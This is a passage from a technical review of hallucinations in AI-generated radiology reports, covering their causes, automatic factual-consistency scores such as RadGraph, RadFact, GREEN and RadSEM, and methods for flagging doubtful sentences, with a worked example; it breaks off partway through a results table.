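Radiologists base their reports on more than the image. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) lists other influences, including earlier exams and communication between medical staff. Ramesh and colleagues found that more than 76% of the training reports they analyzed referred to earlier exams, as cited in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A model trained on these reports without the earlier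 exams learns to treat comparisons with them as a normal part of a report.

The strongest evidence comes from *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, which deleted sentences about earlier exams from the training reports and retrained the model. References to nonexistent exams fell by 99.8%, but the model's F1 score for clinical findings also fell by 4.0%. The true reduction in these references may be smaller, because the paper used the same search terms to choose which sentences to delete and to count the remaining errors. One example report from the final model still describes the outline of the central chest as "stable in appearance", which implies a comparison with an earlier exam.

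Kang and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave their models the missing context, including earlier studies. Temporal hallucinations fell by 12.2% in the findings and 18.0% in the impression. Li and colleagues kept the same training data and adjusted the model's internal activations as it wrote, which also made references to the past less likely. All three experiments support the same cause, making it the best-established explanation for any type of hallucination in radiology reports.

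None of these studies separately tested invented measurements, patient histories or phone calls. Radiologists' reports also contain measurements, histories and records of phone calls, so the same explanation probably applies, but that is an inference.

### The image encoder can lose small findings

A model cannot describe a finding reliably if the encoder's output contains no information about it. Small and faint findings are the most likely to be lost. If a chest X-ray covers 35 cm, the 518-pixel version that MAIRA-1 receives has one pixel for every 0.7 mm, and each patch is nearly a centimetre wide. The edge of a small pneumothorax is a line that can be less than a millimetre thick. When the encoder loses such a line, the model writes the usual sentence, "no pneumothorax".

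Patel and Liu measured this kind of loss in brain MRI. They trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on the output of a frozen encoder (one whose parameters they no longer changed). The probe detected disease in a single study with an AUROC of 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing, but it detected changes between two studies of the same patient with an AUROC of only 0.601. Each image token covered a block of tissue about 16 mm across, while a tumour may grow by less than a millimetre.

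The reports had a matching weakness. Among patients whose disease had worsened, the model called 46% stable and only 27% worse. Adding a module to compare the two scans changed the report score by just 0.0009, as expected if the encoder had already lost the information. But a linear probe can miss patterns that a more complex model could use, and Patel and Liu did not test whether smaller tokens would reduce the errors. The encoder is therefore a likely cause, though this experiment did not isolate its effect.

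Some findings that a model misses are still present in the encoder's output. Lotfinia and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of RAD-DINO, the encoder in MAIRA-1. The classifier was better than all the vision-language models they tested at detecting whether a finding was present. Those models used other encoders, so the comparison cannot show where they lost the information, but it shows that a simple classifier can get more from an X-ray than some large models do.

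Training on text may do little to improve the image encoder. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) argues that rewarding better reports gives the encoder no direct guidance on which visual details to keep. The model can then write better reports by making better use of the information it already extracts from the image, without extracting any more.

### Prompts can mislead the model

The text in the prompt can also make a report less faithful to the image. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CCD*, their paper on contrastive decoding, a method for reducing hallucinations. They prompted LLaVA-Med v1.5 with frontal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and a standard instruction to write a report, then repeated the test with different sections of the original report added to the prompt. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not explain the differences.

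The table shows four of their scores, all out of 100. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the clinical terms and relations match the reference report, and the others measure agreement on a single finding:

| Section added | RadGraph-F1 | Pleural effusion F1 | Cardiomegaly F1 | Edema F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.59 | 54.24 | 7.49 | 11.59 |
| Indication | 7.01 | 48.38 | 14.39 | 15.11 |
| Technique | 7.35 | 53.22 | 8.01 | 0.90 |
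| Comparison | 5.88 | 41.84 | 6.29 | 2.67 |
| History | 7.53 | 52.29 | 12.61 | 12.48 |
| All | 5.80 | 43.18 | 11.45 | 19.19 |

Of the individual sections, Comparison lowered the RadGraph score the most. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mentions of earlier exams that the model could not check. The Indication section nearly doubled the score for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but lowered it for pleural effusion. Even the Technique section, which describes how the X-ray was taken, nearly eliminated correct reporting of edema.

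The experiment shows that the prompt changed the reports, but it did not measure how often the model hallucinated. An F1 score also falls when a model omits a finding, so omissions may explain some of the drop. LLaVA-Med was also a weak model to begin with, and the version that Lotfinia and colleagues tested did not use the image to answer. Kang and colleagues found that clinical context improved reports when models had learned to use it, so the result does not mean that developers should leave context out.

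*Modalens* (2026) is a cleaner test of whether a model relies on text instead of the image. Researchers put 14 questions about each of 3,199 chest X-ray cases to MedGemma-27B, then swapped the image and asked again. The answer changed in 20.94% of trials without a radiology report in the prompt, but in only 4.26% with one. Many answers should have stayed the same because the new image usually came from the same patient, but that cannot explain the gap, since the image swaps were the same in both conditions. Relying on a report is sensible if it describes the current image, but an outdated report could cause the model to miss a new finding.

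### Decoding turns doubt into a statement

In the edema example, greedy decoding would produce a statement that the patient has edema because 54% is more than 46%. Sampling would produce that statement in about half of the runs. Neither method checks the finished sentence against the image. This follows from how decoding works, but the image-swap tests do not measure how many false statements it adds in practice.

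A model that is unsure whether an image shows edema could write "possible edema". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation discourage such answers. If a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting uncertainty. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess scores −0.6 on average, so "I don't know" is the better choice. Most evaluations use the first scoring method.

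The argument also covers models not trained to pass tests. A model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will generate some false ones just by imitating plausible text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their preferences can reinforce overconfidence.

This work concerns language models in general, and applying it to radiology is an inference. A model that only imitates radiologists' reports also learns their cautious phrases, such as "may represent pneumonia". Radiologists use these phrases when they are unsure about an image, but the model's predictions may be uncertain for different images. Imitating how often radiologists hedge therefore does not teach the model which of its own findings to hedge.

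### What calibration can and cannot fix

Calibration is most useful when the model's probabilities already reflect its doubt but the report's text doesn't show it. If the report gave a confidence of 54% beside "there is pulmonary edema", the radiologist would know to look again. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so their probabilities may be useful here too. Likelihood calibration could also make the model prefer the more factual sentence.

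However, a model's confidence may not indicate whether a statement came from the image. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Some correct answers changed, so they had depended on that area, but the models had been no more confident in those answers than in others. A verifier that works from text alone could also fail to detect whether a statement came from the image.

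The correct probability also depends on the hospital's patients. If only 40% of patients with an enlarged heart at another hospital have edema, the same weak image evidence would give a probability of 25%. A model that still gave 54% would be overconfident there, even if its confidence had matched the error rate at the first hospital.

Comparisons with unseen exams do not need calibration, because software can flag "unchanged" whenever the model received no earlier exam.

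Calibration cannot restore information that the encoder lost. Suppose 100 X-rays produce practically the same encoder output, and ten of them show a faint nodule. The model can do no better than assign each patient a 10% probability of having a nodule. That probability is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the ten patients from the other ninety. Finding them requires a sharper image, a better encoder or a radiologist who looks at the original X-ray.

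## Scoring a report for factual consistency

To score thousands of drafts, most researchers use software that compares each one with its reference report and returns a number. Some scores compare words, some compare labels or clinical terms, and others check whole statements. None of the scores below uses the image, so any errors in the reference report affect all of them.

The worked case shows how much the choice of score matters. Its reference report describes a small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax, a normal heart and a healed rib fracture. The draft puts the effusion on the right, compares the heart with an exam the model never received, adds an 8 mm nodule and omits the fracture.

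### Word overlap: BLEU

BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many of the draft's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. The common version, BLEU-4, uses sequences of one to four words. For each length *n*, $p_n$ is the share of the draft's sequences that also occur in the reference. The score is

$$\text{BLEU-4} = B \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where *B* is a penalty for drafts shorter than the reference, and equals 1 for all others.

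Without punctuation, the draft in the worked case shares 10 of its 23 words with the reference, 7 of its 22 two-word sequences, 6 of its 21 three-word sequences and 5 of its 20 four-word sequences. Its BLEU-4 score is therefore 0.32. Moving the effusion to the correct side would raise the score to 0.40. Changing "Heart size is normal" to "The heart is not enlarged", which means the same, would lower it to 0.12. The harmless rewording thus lowers the score more than twice as much as the error does, though the error could lead a doctor to drain the wrong side of the chest.

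BERTScore compares numerical representations of words in context, so it is more tolerant of synonyms. But "effusion" and "no effusion" share a topic and most of their wording, and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *RadSEM* that such similarity scores may reward a draft that contradicts the reference.

### Labels for 14 observations: CheXbert F1

CheXbert is a program that turns a chest X-ray report into 14 labels: 12 for abnormalities, one for medical devices and one for "No Finding". Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained it on the output of an older rule-based program and then on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists. It marks each abnormality as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report does not mention it.

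To score a draft, researchers run CheXbert on both reports and compare the labels. They often count only the positive ones and calculate

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of labels that are positive in both reports, *FP* the number positive only in the draft and *FN* the number positive only in the reference.

In the worked case, pleural effusion is positive in both reports, the nodule is a false positive under "Lung Lesion", and the missed fracture is a false negative. F1 is therefore 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. The labels do not record side or severity, so the effusion counts as a match despite being on the wrong side, and would also match if the draft said "large" instead of "small". Missing the old rib fracture lowers the score as much as inventing the nodule, and correctly ruling out a pneumothorax does not raise it.

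The labels can be wrong. Smit and colleagues tested CheXbert on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports and found an average F1 of 0.798, close to the 0.805 that one radiologist reached when judged against another. F1 was 0.928 for pneumothorax but only 0.664 for lung lesions, so the label that covers the invented nodule is one of the less reliable ones. CheXbert may also work less well at other hospitals. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a second labelling tool, which the team built because CheXbert's performance varied on their dataset.

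"CheXbert F1" may refer to different calculations in different papers. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* notes that some researchers use all 14 labels and others use only five common findings. Some pool the counts for all findings before calculating F1 (the micro average), while others calculate F1 for each finding and average the results (the macro average). Poor performance on rare findings lowers the macro average more than the micro average.

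### Clinical terms and relations: RadGraph F1

RadGraph keeps more detail than a list of labels. For *RadGraph*, Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had radiologists mark up 500 MIMIC-CXR reports and trained a program to do the same. The program finds entities, which are words or phrases for anatomy ("lung") or observations ("effusion"), and classifies each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. It then links the entities with three relations: one entity modifies another, an observation is located at a body part, or one observation suggests another.

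According to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, the software counts the entities that have the same text and type in both reports, and the relations that connect the same entities in the same way. The score is the average of the F1 for entities and the F1 for relations.

One way to mark up "Small left pleural effusion" gives four entities (small, left, pleural, effusion) and three relations ("small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural"). "Small right pleural effusion" shares three of the entities and two of the relations. Its F1 scores are 0.75 for entities and 0.67 for relations, so it would get an average of 0.71 despite describing the wrong side. RadGraph F1 can also be too strict. Entities must match in text, so "cardiomegaly" gets no credit if the radiologist wrote "enlarged heart".

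The program also makes mistakes: its F1 for relations was 0.82 on reports from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-CXR and 0.73 on reports from Stanford. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* argues that, because of these mistakes, even a perfectly faithful draft would score well below 1. That is plausible for a draft worded differently from the reference, but a word-for-word copy would still score 1 because the program would make the same mistakes on both. The paper puts typical scores for current chest X-ray systems between about 0.15 and 0.49 and notes that no validated threshold exists for interpreting them.

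RadGraph scores come in several versions. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) used one as a training reward. Bannur and colleagues scored the same MAIRA-2 reports with two versions and got 34.6 and 39.6 out of 100. If two papers used different versions, readers could mistake a gap that large for progress.

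### Entailment: RadNLI and RadFact

A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is true. In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to classify pairs of sentences from radiology reports as entailment, contradiction or neutral, a method known as RadNLI. For example, "There is no left pleural effusion" contradicts a statement that a left-sided effusion has grown. The model classified 77.8% of 480 test pairs correctly.

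Miura and colleagues combined these judgements with term matching, mainly as a training reward. A term in both reports gets no credit if its sentence contradicts the most similar sentence in the other report. This would catch many reversed findings but could miss a wrong side. "Left effusion" and "right effusion" do not strictly contradict each other, because a patient can have both.

RadFact, which Bannur and colleagues developed to evaluate MAIRA-2, avoids this problem by checking each statement against the whole of the other report. A language model first splits both reports into statements with one finding each. A second prompt then has a language model decide whether the other report entails each statement. The two main results are

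$$\text{logical precision} = \frac{\text{draft statements that the reference entails}}{\text{all draft statements}}$$

$$\text{logical recall} = \frac{\text{reference statements that the draft entails}}{\text{all reference statements}}$$

In the worked case, the reference entails two of the draft's five statements, so precision is 0.4. The draft entails two of the reference's four statements, so recall is 0.5. RadFact is the first of these scores to count "unchanged from the prior exam" as a separate error, although it would not do so if the radiologist had also written the phrase.

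Llama3-70B, the language model that makes the decisions, was right in 92.0% of test cases. But splitting the reports can hide errors, because the instructions for that step are to leave out clinical interpretation, such as "suggestive of pneumonia". When Bannur and colleagues ran this step on MIMIC-CXR reports, more than 96% of the mentions of pneumonia disappeared. A draft could therefore wrongly suggest pneumonia without lowering its score.

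RadFact rejects false statements, but it also rejects statements that the reference does not mention and statements that are only partly wrong. MAIRA-2's logical precision of 52.9% on MIMIC-CXR therefore does not mean that the other 47.1% of its statements were false. On another dataset, GR-Bench, RadFact's precision and recall were both just above 70%, while a chest radiologist who reviewed 20 of the reports accepted 123 of 135 sentences (91%) without changes. One radiologist's review of 20 reports is not enough to measure the gap precisely, but the gap is too large to treat RadFact's rejection rate as a hallucination rate.

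### Significant errors: GREEN

All the scores so far treat errors equally, whether or not they matter to the patient. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to separate significant errors from minor ones. Its training data included 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports in which GPT-4 had identified the errors. The model lists the findings on which two reports agree and counts six types of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that the reference does not make and a missing comparison. The score is

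$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

or 0 if no findings match.

The worked case has two matched findings (no pneumothorax and a normal heart) and two significant errors (the wrong side and the nodule), so GREEN is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. CheXbert F1 is also 0.5, but it counts the effusion as correct, which GREEN counts as an error, and leaves out the two normal findings, which GREEN counts as matches. The GREEN score also depends on which errors the language model classifies as significant. If the missing fracture were classified as significant, the score would be 2/5 = 0.4.

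With this formula, normal findings can hide serious errors. If both reports listed the same four additional normal findings, GREEN would rise to 6/8 = 0.75, although the draft would still have the effusion on the wrong side and an invented nodule. A model may therefore score higher at hospitals where radiologists list many normal findings, even if it is just as dangerous there.

Ostmeier and colleagues compared GREEN scores with six radiologists' error counts for 200 pairs of reports and found a Kendall's tau of 0.63. The paper lists the tau for RadGraph F1 as 0.57 in a table and 0.47 in the text, so it is unclear how much better GREEN was. In a second test, two radiologists chose between two drafts for the same X-ray. GREEN gave the draft they preferred a better score in 62% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 49 to 75%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. GREEN's counts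 of location errors were also further from the radiologists' average than any individual radiologist's, which is a concern for errors such as naming the wrong side.

### Newer scores: RadSEM and Jev

Yang and colleagues published RadSEM in June 2026. They use a language model (GPT-5 in their tests) only to split both reports into single findings and to match them, and leave the scoring to fixed rules:

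1. The language model rewrites each report as sentences with one body part and one finding, and removes comparisons with earlier exams.
2. It matches sentences from the two reports, but never two that could not both be true of the same patient.
3. The software gives full credit for an exact match. If one sentence is more general than the other, or if details such as size are missing, it reduces the credit.
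4. It calculates F1 separately for abnormal and normal findings, then combines them:

$$\text{RadSEM} = 0.9 \times F_{1,\text{abnormal}} + 0.1 \times F_{1,\text{normal}}$$

If the reports contain only normal or only abnormal findings, that group gets all the weight.

In the worked case, none of the abnormal findings match, so their F1 is 0. All the normal findings match, so their F1 is 1, and the RadSEM score is 0.1. Normal findings can't offset serious errors here as they can in GREEN, but the RadSEM score doesn't account for the false comparison.

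To test RadSEM, Yang and colleagues made five versions of each of 2,448 reports, from a harmless rewording to a report with every finding reversed. RadSEM ranked all five correctly for 81.9% of the reports, compared with 7.7% for a one-word version of BLEU and 5.3% for GREEN. The test favours RadSEM, because the researchers created the errors by splitting reports into single findings, as RadSEM does. It also included CT and MRI reports, while GREEN's training focused on chest X-rays. Because the errors were artificial, a score that does well on the test may still disagree with radiologists about real drafts.

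Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, published in September, looked for a cheaper method. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The researchers split both reports into statements and had Jev judge whether the opposite report supports, contradicts or does not address each one. The score is an estimated number of errors, so lower is better:

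$$E = \sum_{\text{draft statements}} (p_{\text{contradicted}} + p_{\text{not addressed}}) + \sum_{\text{reference statements}} p_{\text{not addressed}}$$

The second sum leaves out contradictions so that a reversed finding does not count twice. If Jev were certain of every answer and treated the wrong side as a contradiction, the worked case would score 4, one point each for the side, the comparison, the nodule and the missing fracture. Jev's judgements cost less than three US cents per 100 pairs of reports, excluding the cost of splitting the reports.

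The table shows how correcting only the side of the effusion in the draft would change the scores. It assumes that the software labels, splits and matches every finding correctly.

| Score | Original draft | With the correct side |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| CheXbert positive F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RadFact precision | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| RadFact recall | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GREEN | 0.50 | 0.75 |
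| RadSEM | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Jev error count (lower is better) | 4 | 3 |

### Agreement with radiologists' error counts

A score is useful only if it matches radiologists' judgements. *Faithful AI in Medicine* reports that an early comparison found BLEU and label F1 did not match these judgements, while BERTScore and RadGraph F1 were more reliable. The same researchers then combined several scores into one, RadCliQ, choosing weights to fit the radiologists' judgements.

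Huang and colleagues repeated this kind of test on two newer datasets in which experts had counted the errors, RadEvalX (100 pairs of reports) and RadEvalExpert (624 pairs). The table shows Kendall's tau, with the signs set so that higher is better. "Number of findings" is a deliberately crude baseline that counts all the statements in both reports without checking whether they are correct.

| Score | RadEvalX, all errors | RadEvalX, significant errors | RadEvalExpert, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors |
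|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.573 | 0.346 | 0.398 | 0.352 |
| GREEN | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.180 | 0.193 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.227 | 0.129 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Number of findings | 0.288 | 0.123 | 0.261 | 0.209 |

On RadEvalExpert, the number of findings in a report correlated better with the experts' error counts than GREEN or RadGraph F1 did. Longer reports have more opportunities for error, so any score that rises with length will partly track the number of errors. GREEN and RadGraph F1 are proportions, so they are at a disadvantage in this test. A high correlation with error counts is therefore weak evidence that a score identifies the right errors, unless it is clearly higher than the correlation from counting findings, as Jev's was on both datasets.

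Jev did less well on significant errors. On RadEvalX, RadMatch, the finding-by-finding method of Corbière and colleagues, reached 0.491, compared with 0.346 for Jev. On a subset of 200 pairs from RadEvalExpert, the figures were 0.485 and 0.259. A practical drawback of RadMatch is that its scores vary between runs. With its default settings, five runs gave identical scores for only 10% of the pairs tested. Setting the temperature to zero raised this to 82%.

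In many of these tests, the experts' error counts also depend on the reference reports, so a score can agree with the experts and still reflect the original radiologist's mistakes.

### The CLARITY study: comparing scores with the image

*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, November 2026) compares 14 versions of automatic scores with judgements based on the images. The researchers needed these judgements to test conformal prediction, but the comparison is also useful by itself.

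They used MedGemma-27B to write ten reports for each exam in a set of MIMIC-CXR studies. The model received the frontal image, any side view and the reason for the exam. Two radiologists then judged the reports for 97 exams, 970 in total, using criteria called CLARITY. These cover 12 categories:

- diaphragm, pleural effusion, pneumothorax and mediastinum (the central part of the chest)
- heart outline, congestion of the heart and lungs, pneumonia and lung opacity
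- bones, soft tissue, abdomen and foreign material such as tubes

The radiologists recorded whether each category was relevant to the patient and whether the report described the finding correctly, described it incorrectly or omitted it. A report was acceptable if every relevant category was correct. The draft in the worked case would fail because of the effusion alone. The missing rib fracture would not matter if the radiologists considered the bones irrelevant.

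The radiologists judged only 39.4% of the generated reports acceptable. They judged the original reports in the same way and accepted 67 of 97 (69%), a lower share than in the study by Sharma and colleagues. The two studies used different standards and cases, so neither gives a general error rate for radiologists. But if nearly a third of the original reports fail a check against the image, agreement with them is an unreliable measure of truth in this dataset.

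For each exam, the researchers then averaged each score over the ten reports and compared the average with the share of those reports that were acceptable. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Score | Correlation with radiologists | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
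| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.479 | 0.295 to 0.630 |
| BERTScore | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.372 | 0.180 to 0.540 |
| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| CheXbert positive F1 | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

The study found no sign that better reports get higher CheXbert F1 scores, even though researchers have used this score to define an acceptable report. The result was negative but not statistically significant, so it does not show that better reports get lower scores. Kontogeorgis and colleagues point to errors in the reference reports and to the equal weight given to all findings. Equal weighting may be a bigger problem for nearly normal X-rays. If the only abnormality is an old fracture and the draft omits it, F1 is 0, but a radiologist might accept the draft.

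GREEN probably did best because it also separates significant errors from minor ones. Its correlation is not directly comparable with the much lower 0.193 that Huang and colleagues found for significant errors on RadEvalExpert, because Spearman's correlation is usually higher than Kendall's tau for the same data, and one study measured the share of acceptable reports while the other counted errors. Ostmeier and colleagues had also trained GREEN partly on MIMIC-CXR reports, which are similar in style to those in the CLARITY study.

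The study has other limits. All the reports came from one model and one dataset. The 97 exams were those the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random sample of the 293 eligible exams. The 12 categories do not cover comparisons with an unseen exam, so a report could make one and still be acceptable. Because the correlations use averages for each exam, they show whether a score can identify exams that the model handles badly, but not whether it can pick the best of ten reports for the same patient.

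### Using the scores

The evidence supports using automatic scores to compare versions of a model, but not to decide whether a report is safe. Even then, one score is not enough. Between MAIRA-1 and MAIRA-2, BLEU-4 rose from 14.2 to 23.1 and RadGraph F1 from 24.3 to 34.6, but RadFact's logical recall rose only from 47.2 to 48.2. Part of the larger gains may come from imitating the radiologists' wording. MAIRA-2 also received the Comparison section, and Bannur and colleagues found that removing it mainly lowered the word-overlap scores.

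Developers should test each version on the same cases with the same score settings, and include at least one score that separates significant errors from minor ones. They should also score the all-normal report that Corbière and colleagues used as a baseline. Several chest X-ray models did better than this report, but most CT models did not, and they added more unsupported findings than correct ones.

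Radiologists should then judge a random sample of reports from each version against the images, without knowing which version produced them. If the radiologists' ranking of the versions matches the ranking by score, developers can use the score to evaluate further small changes to the same model. If the rankings differ, developers should follow the radiologists'. They need to repeat the check when they switch to a new model, hospital or type of scan.

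## Finding the doubtful statements in a report

The scores described so far all need a reference report, and none exists when a model drafts a report for a new patient. A hospital has to find the doubtful statements using the draft, the image, the doctor's request and sometimes the model's internal numbers. Researchers have tried four approaches:

| Approach | Evidence it uses | Access to the report model | Extra work per draft |
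|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across samples | Other drafts for the same image | Control of the temperature | About ten more drafts, each compared with the first |
| Hidden states | The model's internal numbers | Full access to its parameters | One run of a small classifier |
| Text verifier | The draft and the request | None | One run of a small language model |
| Image-based checking | The draft and the image | None | One or more image models, sometimes also a language model |

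Most of these methods score each sentence and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of wrong sentences that the method flags, specificity is the share of correct sentences that it does not flag, and precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong. Most of the studies below count a sentence as wrong if software could not match it to the reference report. Those sentences include false and unsupported statements, but also some true ones that the radiologist did not mention.

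### Agreement across repeated drafts

When a model is unsure about a finding, repeated sampling tends to produce reports that disagree about it. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024), in *RadFlag*, use this disagreement as a warning sign:

1. The report model writes the draft at a low temperature (0.1).
2. It writes ten more reports for the same image at a higher temperature.
3. For each sentence in the draft, GPT-4 counts how many of the ten reports support it fully or partly.
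4. The software flags the sentence if the count is below a threshold, which the researchers set on 300 held-out reports so that it would rarely flag correct sentences.

For the report model MedVersa, the threshold was 6 out of 10. In 208 test reports, RadFlag flagged 201 sentences, of which 147 were wrong, a precision of 73%. But it missed 375 other wrong sentences, so its sensitivity was only 28%. The results for a second model, RaDialog, were similar (71% precision and 24% sensitivity). With a stricter threshold for MedVersa, precision rose to 82% and sensitivity fell to 16%.

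GPT-4 also labelled which sentences were wrong by comparing them with the reference reports, and its labels matched those of clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4 for both steps may make RadFlag look more accurate than it is.

The counting rules determine which errors RadFlag can find. In the worked case, RadFlag would flag the invented nodule if only two of the ten extra reports mentioned one. An effusion on the wrong side is harder to catch because GPT-4 treats a small difference in location or severity as partial support, so a report of a left effusion could count in favour of "small right pleural effusion". GPT-4 also gives partial support when a reference to an earlier exam makes the comparison unclear, so RadFlag might not flag "unchanged from the prior exam". Every report that does not contradict a normal finding counts as support for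 it. RadFlag would therefore flag a false "no pneumothorax" only if at least five of the ten reports described a pneumothorax.

Sensitivity also varied by type of finding. RadFlag flagged 54 of 141 errors about tubes and other devices (38%), but only 9 of 72 about the pleura (13%), the lining around the lungs where effusions and pneumothoraces occur. These figures assume that two column headings in the paper's table are swapped, because the columns match the totals given elsewhere only if they are.

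Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, also compare a draft with ten samples, but they replace GPT-4 with two of the scoring tools described earlier. For a whole report, the uncertainty is one minus the average GREEN score between the draft and the samples. For a single sentence *s*, it is

$$U(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{\text{terms in } s \text{ that also occur in sample } t}{\text{all terms in } s}$$

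The terms are RadGraph's labelled entities. The formula ignores the relations between them, which makes it weak at detecting left-right errors. Suppose five samples describe a small right pleural effusion and five a small left one. The draft's "small right pleural effusion" has four terms. Five samples contain all four and the rest contain three, so the uncertainty is only 0.125, even though half the samples put the effusion on the left.

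Rejecting the 20% of RaDialog reports with the highest uncertainty raised the average GREEN score of the rest by 10%. Both the uncertainty and the grade were computed with GREEN, so this test favours the method. The correlation between uncertainty and GREEN score was −0.53 overall, where −1 would be ideal, but only −0.08 for reports involving pneumothorax. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model saw too few cases of pneumothorax in training.

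### Why agreement misses repeated errors

Sampling measures how often the model makes a statement, which may have little to do with whether the statement is true. Let *q* be the probability that a sampled report supports a given sentence. With RadFlag's threshold for MedVersa, and treating the ten samples as independent, the probability of a flag is

$$P(\text{flag}) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{10}{k} q^k (1-q)^{10-k}$$

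| Probability that a sample supports the sentence | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|
| 20% | 99% |
| 54% | 52% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 90% | 0.2% |

The formula does not account for whether the sentence is correct. If the image encoder fails to capture the thin line of a small pneumothorax, nearly every sample will include "no pneumothorax", and the false statement will pass with all ten samples in agreement. The same happens if the model has learned from its training reports to add edema whenever the heart is enlarged. Drawing 100 samples instead of ten would give a better estimate of *q*, but the error would still pass. A higher temperature would make the samples disagree more about correct statements as well as false ones.

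The results of Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. In 82.9% of RaDialog's reports, the most uncertain sentence also matched the reference report least well, while the least uncertain sentence was the best match in only 59.1%. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but a sentence shouldn't be trusted just because there is agreement. The researchers say that their method misses errors the model makes with confidence.

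### Reading the model's hidden states

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, and the model calculates the next token's probabilities from the last layer's hidden state. Because the image also influences the hidden states, they may contain signs of whether the image supported a sentence. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and Rajpurkar, 2024) trained a classifier to look for such signs in MedVersa's hidden states.

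The software splits the draft into single findings. For each finding, it takes every token's hidden state from layer 16, which consists of 4,096 numbers. A small network weighs and combines these hidden states into a risk score between 0 and 1. The network's training data came from 1,923 examinations. GPT-4o had labelled a finding in this data as a hallucination if the reference report supported it only partly or not at all.

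On 424 examinations of other patients, ReXTrust reached an AUROC of 0.875, meaning it gave a randomly chosen wrong finding a higher risk than a randomly chosen correct one 87.5% of the time. RadFlag reached 0.800 on the same findings. A simpler method based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, reached 0.736. Combining ReXTrust with RadFlag gave 0.882, a small gain that requires ten extra reports.

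ReXTrust did less well on some urgent findings. Its F1 score was 0.84 for pleural effusion, but 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes. These scores cover only findings whose risk scores were in the top or bottom quarter, where the classifier should be most reliable.

Once trained, the classifier adds little computing time because the model has already produced the hidden states. Most of the effort goes into building it, since developers need a set of labelled drafts and access to the model's parameters, which companies often withhold. They also have to adapt the classifier to each report model, because different models represent the same information with different numbers.

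### A separate verifier that reads only text

*Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (Thomas, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that needs no access to the model that wrote the report. Researchers first developed process reward models to check each step of a solution to a maths problem. The Stanford team applies them to radiology reports by treating each sentence as a step.

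The verifier is a small language model with 0.5 or 3 billion parameters. It receives the Indication, Technique and Comparison sections, followed by the draft one sentence at a time. After each sentence it predicts a label, 1 for correct or 0 for wrong, and that label becomes part of the input for the next sentence. The score for sentence $s_i$ is

$$p_i = P(y_i = 1 \mid \text{context}, s_1, y_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, s_i)$$

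where $y_i$ is the label of sentence *i*. An early mistake can therefore affect the scores of later sentences.

To train the verifier, the researchers had MAIRA-2 write reports for MIMIC-CXR and used RadNLI to label about 203,000 sentences. A sentence counted as correct if at least one sentence in the reference report entailed it. They also trained a version of ReXTrust on MAIRA-2's hidden states and tested both methods on reports from MAIRA-2 and another model, CheXagent. The table shows AUROC.

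| Method | MAIRA-2 reports | CheXagent reports |
|---|---|---|
| ReXTrust | 0.819 | 0.411 |
| Text verifier, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.834 | 0.729 |
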